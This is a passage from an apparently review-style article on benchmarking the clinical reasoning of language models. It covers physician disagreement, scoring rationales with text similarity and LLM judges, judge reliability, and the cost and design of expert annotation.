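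Physicians sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench response twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

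Physicians also disagree when instructions are vague or information is missing. If a question doesn't give the patient's age, one grader may assume a young adult and another a pensioner, and they may reach different grades even though both apply the criterion correctly. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty.

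Physicians can also understand the case and the instructions the same way but differ in clinical judgment. One emergency doctor might order a scan for a small risk of a clot, while another thinks the radiation and false alarms outweigh the benefit. Surprisingly, physicians in HealthBench split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was a real medical one, almost exactly the rate for cases with no uncertainty.

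Borgohain and Mariathas take this as evidence that clinical ambiguity is not the main cause of disagreement. But the physicians were grading responses, not treating patients. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a response should admit the evidence is unclear. Their difference would probably show if each had to write a rationale for one treatment.

Most of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench remains unexplained. Missing context accounts for about 3% of the variation. Harsh graders also explain little, since dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty and response length did little to predict where physicians would disagree.

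Expert review of physicians' disagreements can show how many matter clinically. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of oncologists answer 500 questions about the records of 100 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The pairs agreed directly on 65.2% of the questions. Kappa was 0.69 for questions that needed a single record and 0.57 for those that required applying criteria across many documents. A senior haematologist then reviewed the disagreements. Of those that stayed in the dataset, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% involved differences too small to matter clinically, and 8.4% were clinically significant.

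The raw figure therefore overstated how much these oncologists disagreed. The same could easily happen with written rationales, because two physicians may make the same argument in different words or divide it into different steps.

### What adjudication and larger panels can repair

Each common remedy works on some of these causes and not on others.

| Remedy | Error | Vague instructions | Differences in judgment |
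|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication by another expert | Catches errors that cause a split | Imposes the adjudicator's reading | Replaces two opinions with one |
| Discussion until consensus | Catches errors that somebody notices | Can expose the vague wording | Hides the difference |
| A larger panel | Cancels out independent errors | Averages the readings but leaves the wording vague | Shows how opinion divides, if the benchmark publishes the split |
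| Several references | Risks adding a wrong one | Helps little | Keeps each defensible line of reasoning |

Vague instructions need rewriting, as in Revised-IDEA, preferably before the main annotation starts, because adding more physicians mostly gives a more precise average of their guesses about what the instructions mean.

Adjudication begins only when two physicians differ, so no one reviews a mistake that both make. An adjudicator can also choose the wrong side. Moll and colleagues found errors in the settled reference answers that could have arisen either way when they tested an AI system against them. The system differed from the reference on 115 questions. The senior haematologist judged the reference wrong on 11 of these, despite two annotators and an adjudicator. On another 39, both answers were defensible from the record.

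A single adjudicated rationale does not show how much the physicians disagreed. A conclusion that three physicians reached independently looks the same in the dataset as one that two reached over the third's objection. A model that reasons like the dissenting physician loses as much credit as one that invents a finding. Publishing the original rationales alongside the final one would let a grader distinguish these cases with little extra work, since the physicians have already written them.

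Script concordance tests traditionally handle disagreement among physicians better than a consensus answer does. A large panel answers each item, and the usual scoring rule gives partial credit for an answer that only a minority of the panel chose. ER-Reason uses the same kind of question but scores models against a consensus from three physicians. Mehandru and colleagues explain that emergency specialists are scarce and the annotation is demanding. The small panel is understandable, but scoring against a consensus removes the partial credit that accounts for honest disagreement.

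### Does physician agreement set a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement sets "a structural ceiling on performance". They argue that if doctors agree with one another only 70% of the time, a model's score above 70% can't be meaningful.

A small calculation shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that each question has a correct yes-or-no verdict and that every physician, working independently, gives it 80% of the time. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

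$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A model that is always right will agree with any one physician 80% of the time, which is higher than the 68% rate at which physicians agree with each other. It can't do better than 80% against a single physician, but this limit rises as the panel grows, because the physicians' separate errors cancel out. The model's agreement is about 90% with the majority verdict of three physicians and about 94% with that of five.

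By a popular standard, which Mehandru and colleagues share, models should agree with physicians at least as strongly as physicians agree with one another. But ER-Reason scores models against an adjudicated consensus, while the physicians' figure comes from comparing two individuals. This difference can make a model look better than a physician when it is only as good. In the example, a model that is right 80% of the time, like each physician, would match the majority of three about 74% of the time, while two physicians would agree 68% of the time.

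*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this mismatch when it checks an automatic grader. It compares each of three senior physicians' judgments with a reference built from the other two, and a fourth physician decides where those two differ. The physicians, like the grader, are therefore compared with a settled reference.

In real data, too, individual clinicians can score well above the level at which they agree with one another. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes. Their agreement with one another was 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale. Against an adjudicated standard, their individual weighted kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The two coefficients are not identical, but that difference can't explain so wide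 a gap, so 0.44 is unlikely to be a ceiling on individual performance. Five of the eleven models tested matched or exceeded the clinicians' pooled figure of 0.52.

That study also shows that a model can agree with physicians as often as they agree with one another and still be unsafe, because its errors can be more serious. No clinician misplaced a patient by two classes, but several models did. Moll and colleagues found the same pattern in their myeloma records. Their system's error rate was 12.2%, slightly below the 13.6% rate at which experts disagreed, but 57.8% of its errors were clinically significant, compared with 18.8% of the experts' disagreements.

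The calculation depends on physicians making their mistakes independently. Doctors who trained on the same textbooks can share a mistake, and then a bigger panel only makes the wrong answer look more secure. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with clinical guidelines. It found 28 criteria that contradicted the guideline and another 67 for which the guideline contained nothing relevant. A language model did most of the matching, and guidelines can be out of date. But researchers can look up and resolve contradictions with a guideline, which they could not have found by counting how many physicians agreed.

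## How is a model's reasoning scored against a rationale?

Scoring a model's reasoning means comparing its text with the reference rationale physicians have agreed on. The two rarely look alike. A model may write a page where the physicians wrote three short steps, or make the same argument in a different order. Researchers have tried several ways to compare the texts despite these differences, from counting shared words to prompting a second model about each step.

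### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic methods come from research on translation and summarising. BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in one text also occur in a reference, while ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Both score wording rather than meaning. If the physicians wrote "*Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause", the answer "*Streptococcus pneumoniae* is the most common cause" would match on five of its seven words despite naming the wrong bacterium, while the correct answer "The likeliest culprit is *S. aureus*" would match on only three of its six.

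BERTScore is meant to fix this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning in context. Words with similar meanings have similar numbers, so "culprit" can match "cause". But the names of two lung bacteria also appear in similar sentences, so a method like this can easily treat them as close in meaning.

Similarity scores can misrepresent how well a model's rationale agrees with a person's. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early medical test, two fifth-year medical students rated 345 plain-language summaries of clinical trials and wrote a rationale for each rating. Several language models did the same. Each model's average BERTScore against the students' rationales was between 0.02 and 0.22, where 1 means identical. Some of the low scores came from real disagreement, but others did not. For example, one student noted that the summary mentioned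 the comparator, a placebo. Llama-2 made much the same point in a longer sentence and scored −0.18. Alpaca, a weaker model, tended to repeat phrases from the rating scale, which the students also used. This raised its overlap with them although its rationales had little content. Graders of diagnostic reasoning face the same problem, although these rationales justified ratings rather than diagnoses.

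Text similarity can even fall as models improve. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* (Liu and Kolachalama, 2026) tested seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on five sets of medical exam questions. On every set, the more accurate models tended to have lower BERTScores, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.93. The study covers only one family of models, and accuracy is not the same as good reasoning. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch with experts' grades on MedThink-Bench, where Med42-70B had the highest BERTScore of the twelve models tested and the lowest score from the experts.

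As an alternative, Liu and Kolachalama count how many of the patient's details, such as symptoms and their timing, reappear in the response. Across the seven models, this count rose with accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.93. For individual responses, however, its correlation with a correct answer was never above 0.09. A score can therefore rank models sensibly and still be nearly useless for judging a single answer. Liu and Kolachalama acknowledge that the count also can't detect bad reasoning about details that a model has repeated accurately.

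### Checking one step at a time

A language model can recognise the same point in different words, which makes it a natural replacement for word counts. The step-by-step score from the pneumonia case has a general form. Let $S_i$ be the set of physician steps for question $i$, $q_i$ the question, $r_i$ the model's whole rationale, and $J$ the judge's verdict. Reasoning recall for that question, and the average over all $N$ questions, are

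$$R_i = \frac{|\{s \in S_i : J(q_i, r_i, s) = \text{yes}\}|}{|S_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Every question has equal weight in the average, so a step counts for more when its question has fewer steps. A model that misses one step loses half the marks on a two-step question, but a tenth on a ten-step question.

Each grading call includes the question, the model's complete rationale and one physician step, so the verdict on one step can't influence the next. The model's steps don't have to match the physicians' one to one, because one long sentence in the rationale can support several physician steps.

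In MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues give their judge, o4-mini, the whole list of reference reasons and the model's whole trace in one call. The judge writes out the points for and against each possible match, then lists the matching statements from the trace verbatim for each reference reason. An empty list counts as a miss. The copied statements make the verdicts easy for a physician to check, but when a judge works through a list, one decision may affect another.

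The score also depends on which trace is graded. Wu and colleagues had each model answer every case ten times. If any answers were correct, they scored the trace for a randomly chosen correct one. Their recall figures therefore describe a model's more successful attempts and probably overstate how well it reasons on a typical attempt.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows what recall measures and what it misses. A patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The case report gives a diagnosis of schizophrenia, reached after ruling out three other causes: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another illness. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned only one of the three reasons, the normal copper results, so its recall was 1/3. It attributed the psychosis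 to the transplant. After Wu and colleagues trained the same model on reasoning from other case reports, it covered all three reasons and diagnosed schizophrenia.

The trace with perfect recall also contains a backwards argument. The model rules out rejection of the new liver due to missed medication because tacrolimus levels were low, but a low level of an anti-rejection drug would normally make missed doses, and rejection, more likely. This error doesn't lower the model's score, because no reference reason covers it. The judge's instructions similarly allow a match when the model adds a claim that isn't in the reference reason. In their example, "the patient has a fever due to a viral infection" matches the reference reason "the patient has a fever", whether or not the patient has a virus.

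### Scoring the rest of the trace

To catch errors like the one about tacrolimus, a grader has to examine the model's own steps as well as the physicians'. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built an automatic system for this, the Reasoning Evaluator, for their benchmark MedR-Bench. It splits a trace into steps and sets aside those that only repeat earlier ones. It then checks the remaining steps against medical sources online and looks for the reference steps in the trace. This produces three scores:

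$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{steps that add something}}{\text{all steps}}$$

$$\text{factuality} = \frac{\text{correct steps among those that add something}}{\text{steps that add something}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{reference steps found}}{\text{all reference steps}}$$

Completeness is the same measure as reasoning recall, and factuality is a form of reasoning precision. Suppose a trace has ten steps, of which two are repeats and one of the other eight is false. It includes two of the three reference steps. Its efficiency is 8/10, or 0.80, its factuality is 7/8, or 0.875, and its completeness is 2/3, or 0.67. Removing the repeats before calculating factuality stops a model from raising that score by restating something true.

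Around 90% of the reasoning steps from the five models that Qiu and colleagues tested were factually correct, but the models often left out important steps, which a single combined score would have hidden. The models also differed in efficiency. When they had to recommend tests for a patient, 98.6% of DeepSeek-R1's steps added something, compared with 86.5% for QwQ, whose developers had trained it to reflect at length. Completeness couldn't be scored for this task because case reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered each test.

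A factuality score still doesn't measure whether true steps justify the conclusion. In the pneumonia case, a search of medical sources would confirm Llama's claim that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* can cause hospital-acquired pneumonia, so the step where Llama's argument went wrong would count as correct.

### Giving important steps more weight

Recall treats every reference step as equally important, although forgetting a dangerous drug interaction is far worse than forgetting to mention a patient's age. A weighted rubric addresses this. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

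$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A response that meets one critical criterion (weight 5) and one trivial criterion (weight 1) but misses another critical one scores 6/11, or 0.55. If all three criteria had equal weight, it would score 2/3, or 0.67.

Ismail and colleagues used this formula to score three models from 2026 on their five scenarios. In one scenario, a patient had come into hospital with heart failure, but BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, had since fallen from 1,240 to 680. A critical criterion required the response to treat this as evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models missed it and stuck to the original diagnosis. The clinicians' verdicts on all 184 criteria were as follows:

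| Weight | Number of criteria | Met by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Met by GPT-5.4 | Met by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, since the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The contrast is real, but there were only ten trivial criteria. Among criteria with a weight of 3 or more, performance shows no clear trend, and the models did about as badly on moderately important criteria as on critical ones. A simpler explanation is that the models were good at presentation and poor at hard medicine. They met all five criteria about style and seven of the eight about following instructions, but only 28% to 42% of those about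 reasoning.

One scenario also has a large effect on the scores for critical criteria. In it, a woman pregnant with twins has asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The scenario accounts for 38 of the 108 critical criteria, and all three models missed 33 of those 38. Without it, Gemini and GPT would have met 43% to 50% of the critical criteria, and Claude 57% to 64%.

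The weights made little difference. Over all 184 criteria, Claude scores 45% by simple count and 43% with weights, and the other two models also drop by about two points. More than half of the criteria have the top weight, so they dominate the score either way. Weights only help if rubric writers are willing to rate some criteria as less important.

A weighted average also allows many small successes to make up for one dangerous omission. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the whole score when a response misses a safety-critical item. HealthBench instead subtracts points for harmful content.

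### How closely the judge follows the experts

All these scores depend on the judge's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues checked this most thoroughly, comparing scores from several automatic methods with medical experts' grades for the rationales of all twelve models. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, which they tested with and without the physicians' rationale. Without it, the judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's rationale. It estimated how many steps the question needed, then counted how many of them the model's rationale contained.

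| Method | Scores across the twelve models | Correlation with expert scores | Rank correlation with the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | | |
| Judge with the physicians' rationale | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without it | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text similarity, five measures | 0.55 to 0.63 for BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

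The rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models. Twelve models make 66 pairs. A tau of 0.88 means that the judge with the rationale put about 62 pairs in the same order as the experts. Without the rationale, the judge agreed with the experts on about 35 pairs, hardly better than chance.

Without a reference, the judge also gave scores that were far too high. It gave Med42-70B 0.82, while the experts gave it 0.45. One likely reason is that a judge that has to make its own list of necessary steps tends to take them from the answer it is grading. The physicians' list prevents this by including steps the model may have left out.

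A weak judge is still unreliable when it has a reference. Zhou and colleagues had ten different judges score the same rationales from Llama-3.3-70B. The larger judges gave it between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave it between 0.70 and 0.89. The highest of these scores is above the one experts gave the best of the twelve models, although Llama-3.3-70B was a middling one. The small judges seem to have answered "yes" too readily, and a judge that did so at every step would score every model at 1. Joseph and colleagues had already found small models unreliable in 2024. GPT-4's average ratings of trial summaries had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for three models with 7 billion parameters.

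The wording of the judge's instructions mattered less. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 0.54 and 0.57 across five versions with the same meaning. But that spread is about as wide as the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Two models' scores are comparable only if the same judge graded both with the same instructions.

Even GPT-4o-mini with the rationale misjudged many individual steps. On average, the experts rejected 15% of the steps it credited, and it missed 16% of the steps they credited. These errors nearly cancel out, which helps to explain why its average scores are so close to the experts'. In one case, the judge credited an idea that Qwen3-32B had considered but later rejected. In another, the judge marked a step as missing for lack of key information, but the experts found the essential elements in the text.

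### Did the judge and the experts use the same checklist?

The correlation of up to 0.87 is the main evidence for this kind of grading, but its meaning depends on what the experts did, which Zhou and colleagues describe in two ways. In one, the experts received the question, the answer, the model's rationale and a grading scheme. They decided during grading how many steps the question required and counted how many the model had covered. In the other, ten medical professionals checked whether "each annotated reasoning step" was present in the model's text.

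The result is impressive if the experts wrote their own lists, because two independent standards then led to similar scores. But if they worked from the annotated steps, part of the correlation comes from their using the same checklist as the judge.

The pneumonia case shows how much a shared list can matter. Llama scored 2/3 on the physicians' three steps. Another physician could reasonably drop the doubtful step about the blood count and add one explaining why *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is less likely. Llama would then get credit only for hospital-acquired pneumonia, and its score would fall to 1/3 even though nobody had misread anything. Graders who share a list never disagree in this way, so their scores will correlate more strongly than those of graders who don't.

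The analysis of the judge's errors suggests that the experts did use the annotated steps. Showing that the judge wrongly credited a step requires an expert's verdict on the same step, which would be hard to get if the experts had only counted steps on their own lists. The scores are also consistent with this. Based on the judge's error rates and the experts' average score for MedGemma-27B, the judge should have credited about 78% of that model's steps, and its actual score was 0.77.

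On that reading, the study shows that GPT-4o-mini can look for a physician's points in a text about as an expert would, which is useful because this is the slow part of grading. It doesn't show that those were the right points to look for. The comparison with the unaided judge is also less fair, since only that judge had to work out what a good answer should contain. Physicians who had never seen the reference steps could settle the question by grading a sample of the same rationales.

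### Agreement beyond chance

Jiang and colleagues call the MedThink-Bench correlation promising but not settled, because a judge's scores can correlate with experts' scores without agreeing with them beyond chance. Most studies of judges don't report Cohen's kappa, which measures that agreement, but readers can often estimate it roughly from the other figures.

If the experts' average score for a model on MedThink-Bench is treated as the share of steps they credited, kappa between the judge and the experts is about 0.62 for MedGemma-27B and 0.71 for Med42-70B. The judge's F1 score, however, is higher for MedGemma (0.91) than for Med42 (0.85). The experts credited about three-quarters of MedGemma's steps, so a judge that tended to credit steps would often have agreed with them by chance, and F1, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance agreement. Both kappa estimates are higher than the roughly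 0.36 among the physicians who graded HealthBench, though their task was different and probably harder.

Wu and colleagues checked their judge on a smaller scale. A board-certified physician reviewed its decisions on 89 pairs of a reference reason and a model's trace, drawn from 33 cases, and found 84 correct (94.4%, reported 95% confidence interval 84.8% to 100%). The models' average recall ranged from 32% to 64%, so chance agreement was probably between 50% and 57%, which would put kappa just under 0.9. The result is encouraging, but the physician was verifying decisions the judge had already made, and might have agreed less often if they had graded the pairs before seeing those decisions.

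In the study by Ismail and colleagues, the three models that wrote the responses also served as judges. Each judge marked all 552 combinations of response and criterion, and they agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6%. The clinicians marked 211 of the 552, or 38%, as met. If a judge did so at the same rate, the agreement expected by chance would be

$$p_e = 0.38^2 + 0.62^2 \approx 0.53$$

and kappa would be between about 0.85 and 0.88. That would be very high for any pair of graders in medicine.

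The agreement between the judges and the clinicians is probably too high, because the clinicians reviewed any verdict that at least two judges disputed. Every verdict they changed turned a disagreement into an agreement, while nobody re-examined verdicts where the judges and the clinician had made the same mistake. Agreement before this review would be a fairer figure.

The largest audit of judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), comes from outside medicine. It tested 21 judges on three general benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments of which of two responses was better. On MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, the judges' raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 percentage points lower.

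This gap applies only to MT-Bench, although Jiang and colleagues cite it as a general warning about raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the objectively correct response, and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement explains only part of the MT-Bench gap. Human graders could choose either response or call a tie. If these three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one in three, and the best judge's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77, not the reported 0.51. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa includes them.

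The audit also shows that a judge can give consistent verdicts and still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a test, with a reliability of 0.98 on JudgeBench. But when they swapped the order of the two responses, it changed its verdict on 37% of the items. A judge that checks one step at a time has no pair of responses to swap, but it can also be consistently wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with a fixed random seed and almost no randomness, which makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate.

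GPT-4o-mini, one of the 21 judges, had a kappa of only 0.33 on JudgeBench, where it had no reference, while the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.88. GPT-4o-mini's low score helps explain why the physicians' rationale made such a difference. A small model may lack the knowledge to decide whether an argument is correct, but finding a given point in a text mostly takes careful reading. The near-zero correlations for judging without a rationale may therefore be due as much to a weak judge as to the missing reference, and a stronger judge might need the physicians' steps less.

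## What does expert annotation cost?

Before grading can begin, developers pay physicians once per question to write a rationale, and usually pay again for someone to check it. Grading is a separate cost that recurs with every new model. Projects that publish their costs often combine two or three of these expenses, so a single total can be misleading.

### Writing

Few projects report how long writing takes. The main text of the MedThink-Bench paper gives no writing time, although Zhou and colleagues say that the labour limited the benchmark's size. The closest measurement is in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for grading notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded consultations. They logged 919 hours and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, or one every 17.7 minutes. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost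 about $29.50.

This probably understates the cost of a diagnostic rationale. The rubrics typically had five criteria and tested whether a note recorded the consultation accurately, which is easier than explaining a diagnosis. The final benchmark used only 1,646 of the rubrics, so the same hours come to about 33 minutes and $56 for each one used.

At the other extreme, physicians working on *ClinConsensus* took about 8 hours to write an easy case and 16 to write a hard one, with another 2 to 4 hours for independent review. But they wrote both the case and its 30 criteria, so a rationale would be only part of that work.

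Pay varies even more than time. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. *ProMedical* (2026) paid experienced clinicians $4 to compare two responses against detailed criteria, which took about half an hour, so they earned about $8 an hour, one twenty-fifth of the American rate. *ClinConsensus* estimates that its 2,500 cases cost roughly 1.6 million yuan to construct. This works out to 40 to 46 yuan, or around $6, per reported hour, though the total is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Hours are therefore a better basis than money for comparing projects.

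### Checking

The four physicians who checked 100 cases for Wu and colleagues each reported spending an average of 10 to 20 minutes per case. At that pace, checking all 14,489 cases in MedCaseReasoning would have taken 2,400 to 4,800 hours and cost $240,000 to $480,000 at $100 an hour. Checking is not always much cheaper than writing, because 20 minutes is more than the clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study spent on each accepted rubric.

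Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) give a fuller breakdown in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapted 80 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese medicine. They planned an hour of physician time per case, with 30 minutes for a specialist to revise the material and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. Physicians received about 860,000 yen in total, or 10,750 yen per planned hour. The paper doesn't report how long the work actually took.

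GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese version and cited sources for its changes, and the specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The reviewers didn't know whether a model or a specialist had written each criterion. They requested changes to 5.0% of the model drafts that specialists had accepted and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites, although there were only 45 rewrites.

Checking also uncovered faults in HealthBench's original physician-written criteria. In a conversation about an antidepressant, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the patient split or skip doses. Another deducted 10 points for recommending such changes without first consulting the psychiatrist, so the same advice could receive both scores. GPT-5.5 flagged this conflict, and the physicians changed the reward to a penalty. But only the physicians caught criteria that were clinically redundant or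 too specific, so a model's draft still needed expert review.

### Grading

Zhou and colleagues timed the experts once for each model. The experts took 3,708 minutes on average, or about 7.4 minutes per question. The paper gives no expert cost, but at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, this would be about $6,200 per model. GPT-4o-mini, working from the physicians' steps, took 52 minutes and cost $0.80. Two judges that ran on the researchers' own computers took 75 and 311 minutes. The paper lists their cost as zero, which excludes the cost of running the hardware.

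Newer judges are still cheap. Hisada and colleagues report late-2026 prices of $0.0008 to $0.006 per criterion for commercial models, so grading one set of responses against all 1,022 criteria would cost about $0.90 to $6. The most expensive judge agreed with the physicians' settled verdicts about as well as the cheapest did.

Testing the judge can cost far more than running it. Zhou and colleagues had experts grade all twelve models, which took about 742 hours, estimated from the average grading time. Wu and colleagues had one physician verify their judge's decisions on 33 cases, which takes much less time but gives a less precise estimate of the judge's errors.

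### When does a rationale pay for itself?

Suppose two physicians each spend 20 minutes writing a rationale for a question. This is an assumed figure, slightly above the 17.7 minutes that Shah and colleagues measured for a simpler task. The rationale costs 40 minutes of physician time, after which a judge can grade each new model with almost none. Without the rationale, an expert would spend 7.4 minutes grading each model's answer. If $W$ is the writing time and $g$ the expert grading time saved per model, the number of models needed to break even is

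$$n = \frac{W}{g} = \frac{40}{7.4} \approx 5.4$$

Writing rationales for 500 questions would take 333 hours, while expert grading of six models on the same questions would take 371. Writing therefore saves time only when there are six or more models to grade. The same threshold applies to cost at any rate of pay, as long as writers and graders earn the same.

The cost does depend on how often physicians disagree and how long it takes to resolve each disagreement. In Moll and colleagues' study of myeloma records, pairs of oncologists disagreed on about 35% of questions. At that rate, a third physician who spent 20 minutes on each disagreement would add an average of 7 minutes per question.

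Rationales can also go out of date when guidelines change. If a fifth need complete rewriting each year, which is a high rate for most specialties, upkeep takes an average of 8 minutes per question per year. That is little compared with the grading time saved by a team that tests ten models a year. But a team that tests only one saves just 7.4 minutes of grading per question a year, which is less than upkeep takes, so it never recovers the time spent writing the rationales.

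| Assumptions | Writing pays for itself at |
|---|---|
| Two physicians write for 20 minutes each | 6th model |
| A third also adjudicates 35% of questions | 7th model |
| A third also spends 20 minutes on every question | 9th model |
| Experts still grade a fifth of each model's answers, to check the judge | 7th model |
| A fifth of rationales need rewriting each year, with ten models tested a year | 7th model |
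| The same, with two models tested a year | 12th model |
| The same, with one model tested a year | Never |
| Without a rationale, two experts would grade every answer | 3rd model |

The calculation assumes that a judge with the rationale is an acceptable substitute for an expert. It also depends heavily on how long the rationale takes to write. If it took 8 hours, as an easy *ClinConsensus* case did, the break-even point would be the 65th model.

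Good records can make a benchmark cheaper to update. Hisada and colleagues released the model's drafts and the physicians' reasons for each criterion, partly so that later editors could revise the benchmark when guidelines change. An editor who knows why a criterion exists can update it without working out the whole case again.

### How cost shapes a benchmark

The most common way to save physician time is to give physicians something to correct. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), 11 clinicians checked whether each generated task and its checkpoints matched the answer a specialist had already written in the original consultation. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests how well models spot errors in individual reasoning steps, physicians corrected error labels that a system had produced. A second physician then checked the first one's work.

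A checker who can see a colleague's answer doesn't give an independent opinion, so this arrangement can't show how often physicians would differ. *MedPRMBench* therefore had two physicians work independently on 1,000 of its items. They agreed on 84.7% of the step labels, with a kappa of 0.69. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports a similar compromise. All ten raters marked 200 core questions. Two raters marked each remaining question, with another physician for cases without a consensus. A benchmark can measure disagreement this way without paying a full panel for every question.

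ER-Reason instead kept the panel small throughout. Mehandru and colleagues needed two physicians to score 787 items each, for a total of 1,574 scores before any adjudication. Script concordance tests usually use larger panels, and a panel of 15 physicians, for example, would have needed to provide 11,805 scores. But with only two opinions, we can't tell whether one doctor in three would give an unusual answer or only one in twenty.

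### More cases, more physicians or more detail?

Suppose a project can afford 600 expert gradings of a model's answers. It could have one physician grade 600 cases, or three physicians grade the same 200. The uncertainty in the model's average score has two sources. The model does better on some cases than on others, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and physicians give different marks to the same answer, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. With $N$ cases and $K$ physicians per case, the standard error of the average is

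$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}\right)}$$

For a single clinician in *MedHELM*, about 27% of the variation in marks came from real differences between responses. Using that figure, and measuring the standard error in standard deviations of one physician's marks, gives:

| Use of 600 gradings | Standard error of the average | Reliability of one case's score |
|---|---|---|
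| 600 cases, one physician each | 0.041 | 0.27 |
| 200 cases, three physicians each | 0.051 | 0.53 |

Adding cases makes the average score more precise, which helps to rank models. A developer who wants to know where a particular argument failed benefits from having more physicians per case, because that makes each case's score more reliable. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, outside medicine, rating each item once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice on the same budget.

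This advantage depends on cases being cheap, and a case that needs a new rationale isn't. If each case costs $c_0$ to prepare and each grading costs $c_1$, the most precise average comes from

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_c^2}}$$

With 40 minutes of writing, 7.4 minutes of grading and the *MedHELM* figure, $K$ is 3.8. Using four physicians per case instead of one would then reduce the variance of the average by about a third for the same total time. Once a team has written its rationales, reusing them takes no further writing time, so the best use of time shifts back towards covering more cases.

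The formulas also assume that physicians' errors are independent from case to case. But a strict grader is strict on every case, and having the same few physicians grade more cases doesn't average that out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling large sets of ratings from outside medicine. They simulated two models, one with a share of its responses randomly altered, and estimated how many ratings were needed to tell them apart.

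For a set of social media comments, 500 ratings seemed to be enough when accuracy was the measure. But the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, and the number needed rose to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for this. One rating per comment was still the most efficient choice, whereas for a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, it was 40 per conversation. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators seriously consider using more raters per item. Few medical projects could afford 40, but spreading the work over more physicians makes a benchmark less dependent on the habits of a few, even if only one or two rate each case.

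More detailed rationales make a model's score on a single question less variable. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of covering any given step. If the steps are independent, the standard deviation of its score on one question is 0.26 with three steps and 0.14 with ten. The real gain is smaller, because a model tends to cover or miss related steps together. A model that overlooks hospital-acquired pneumonia will probably miss *Staphylococcus aureus* too. More detail also can't make up for having few cases, because all the steps in a rationale describe the same patient.

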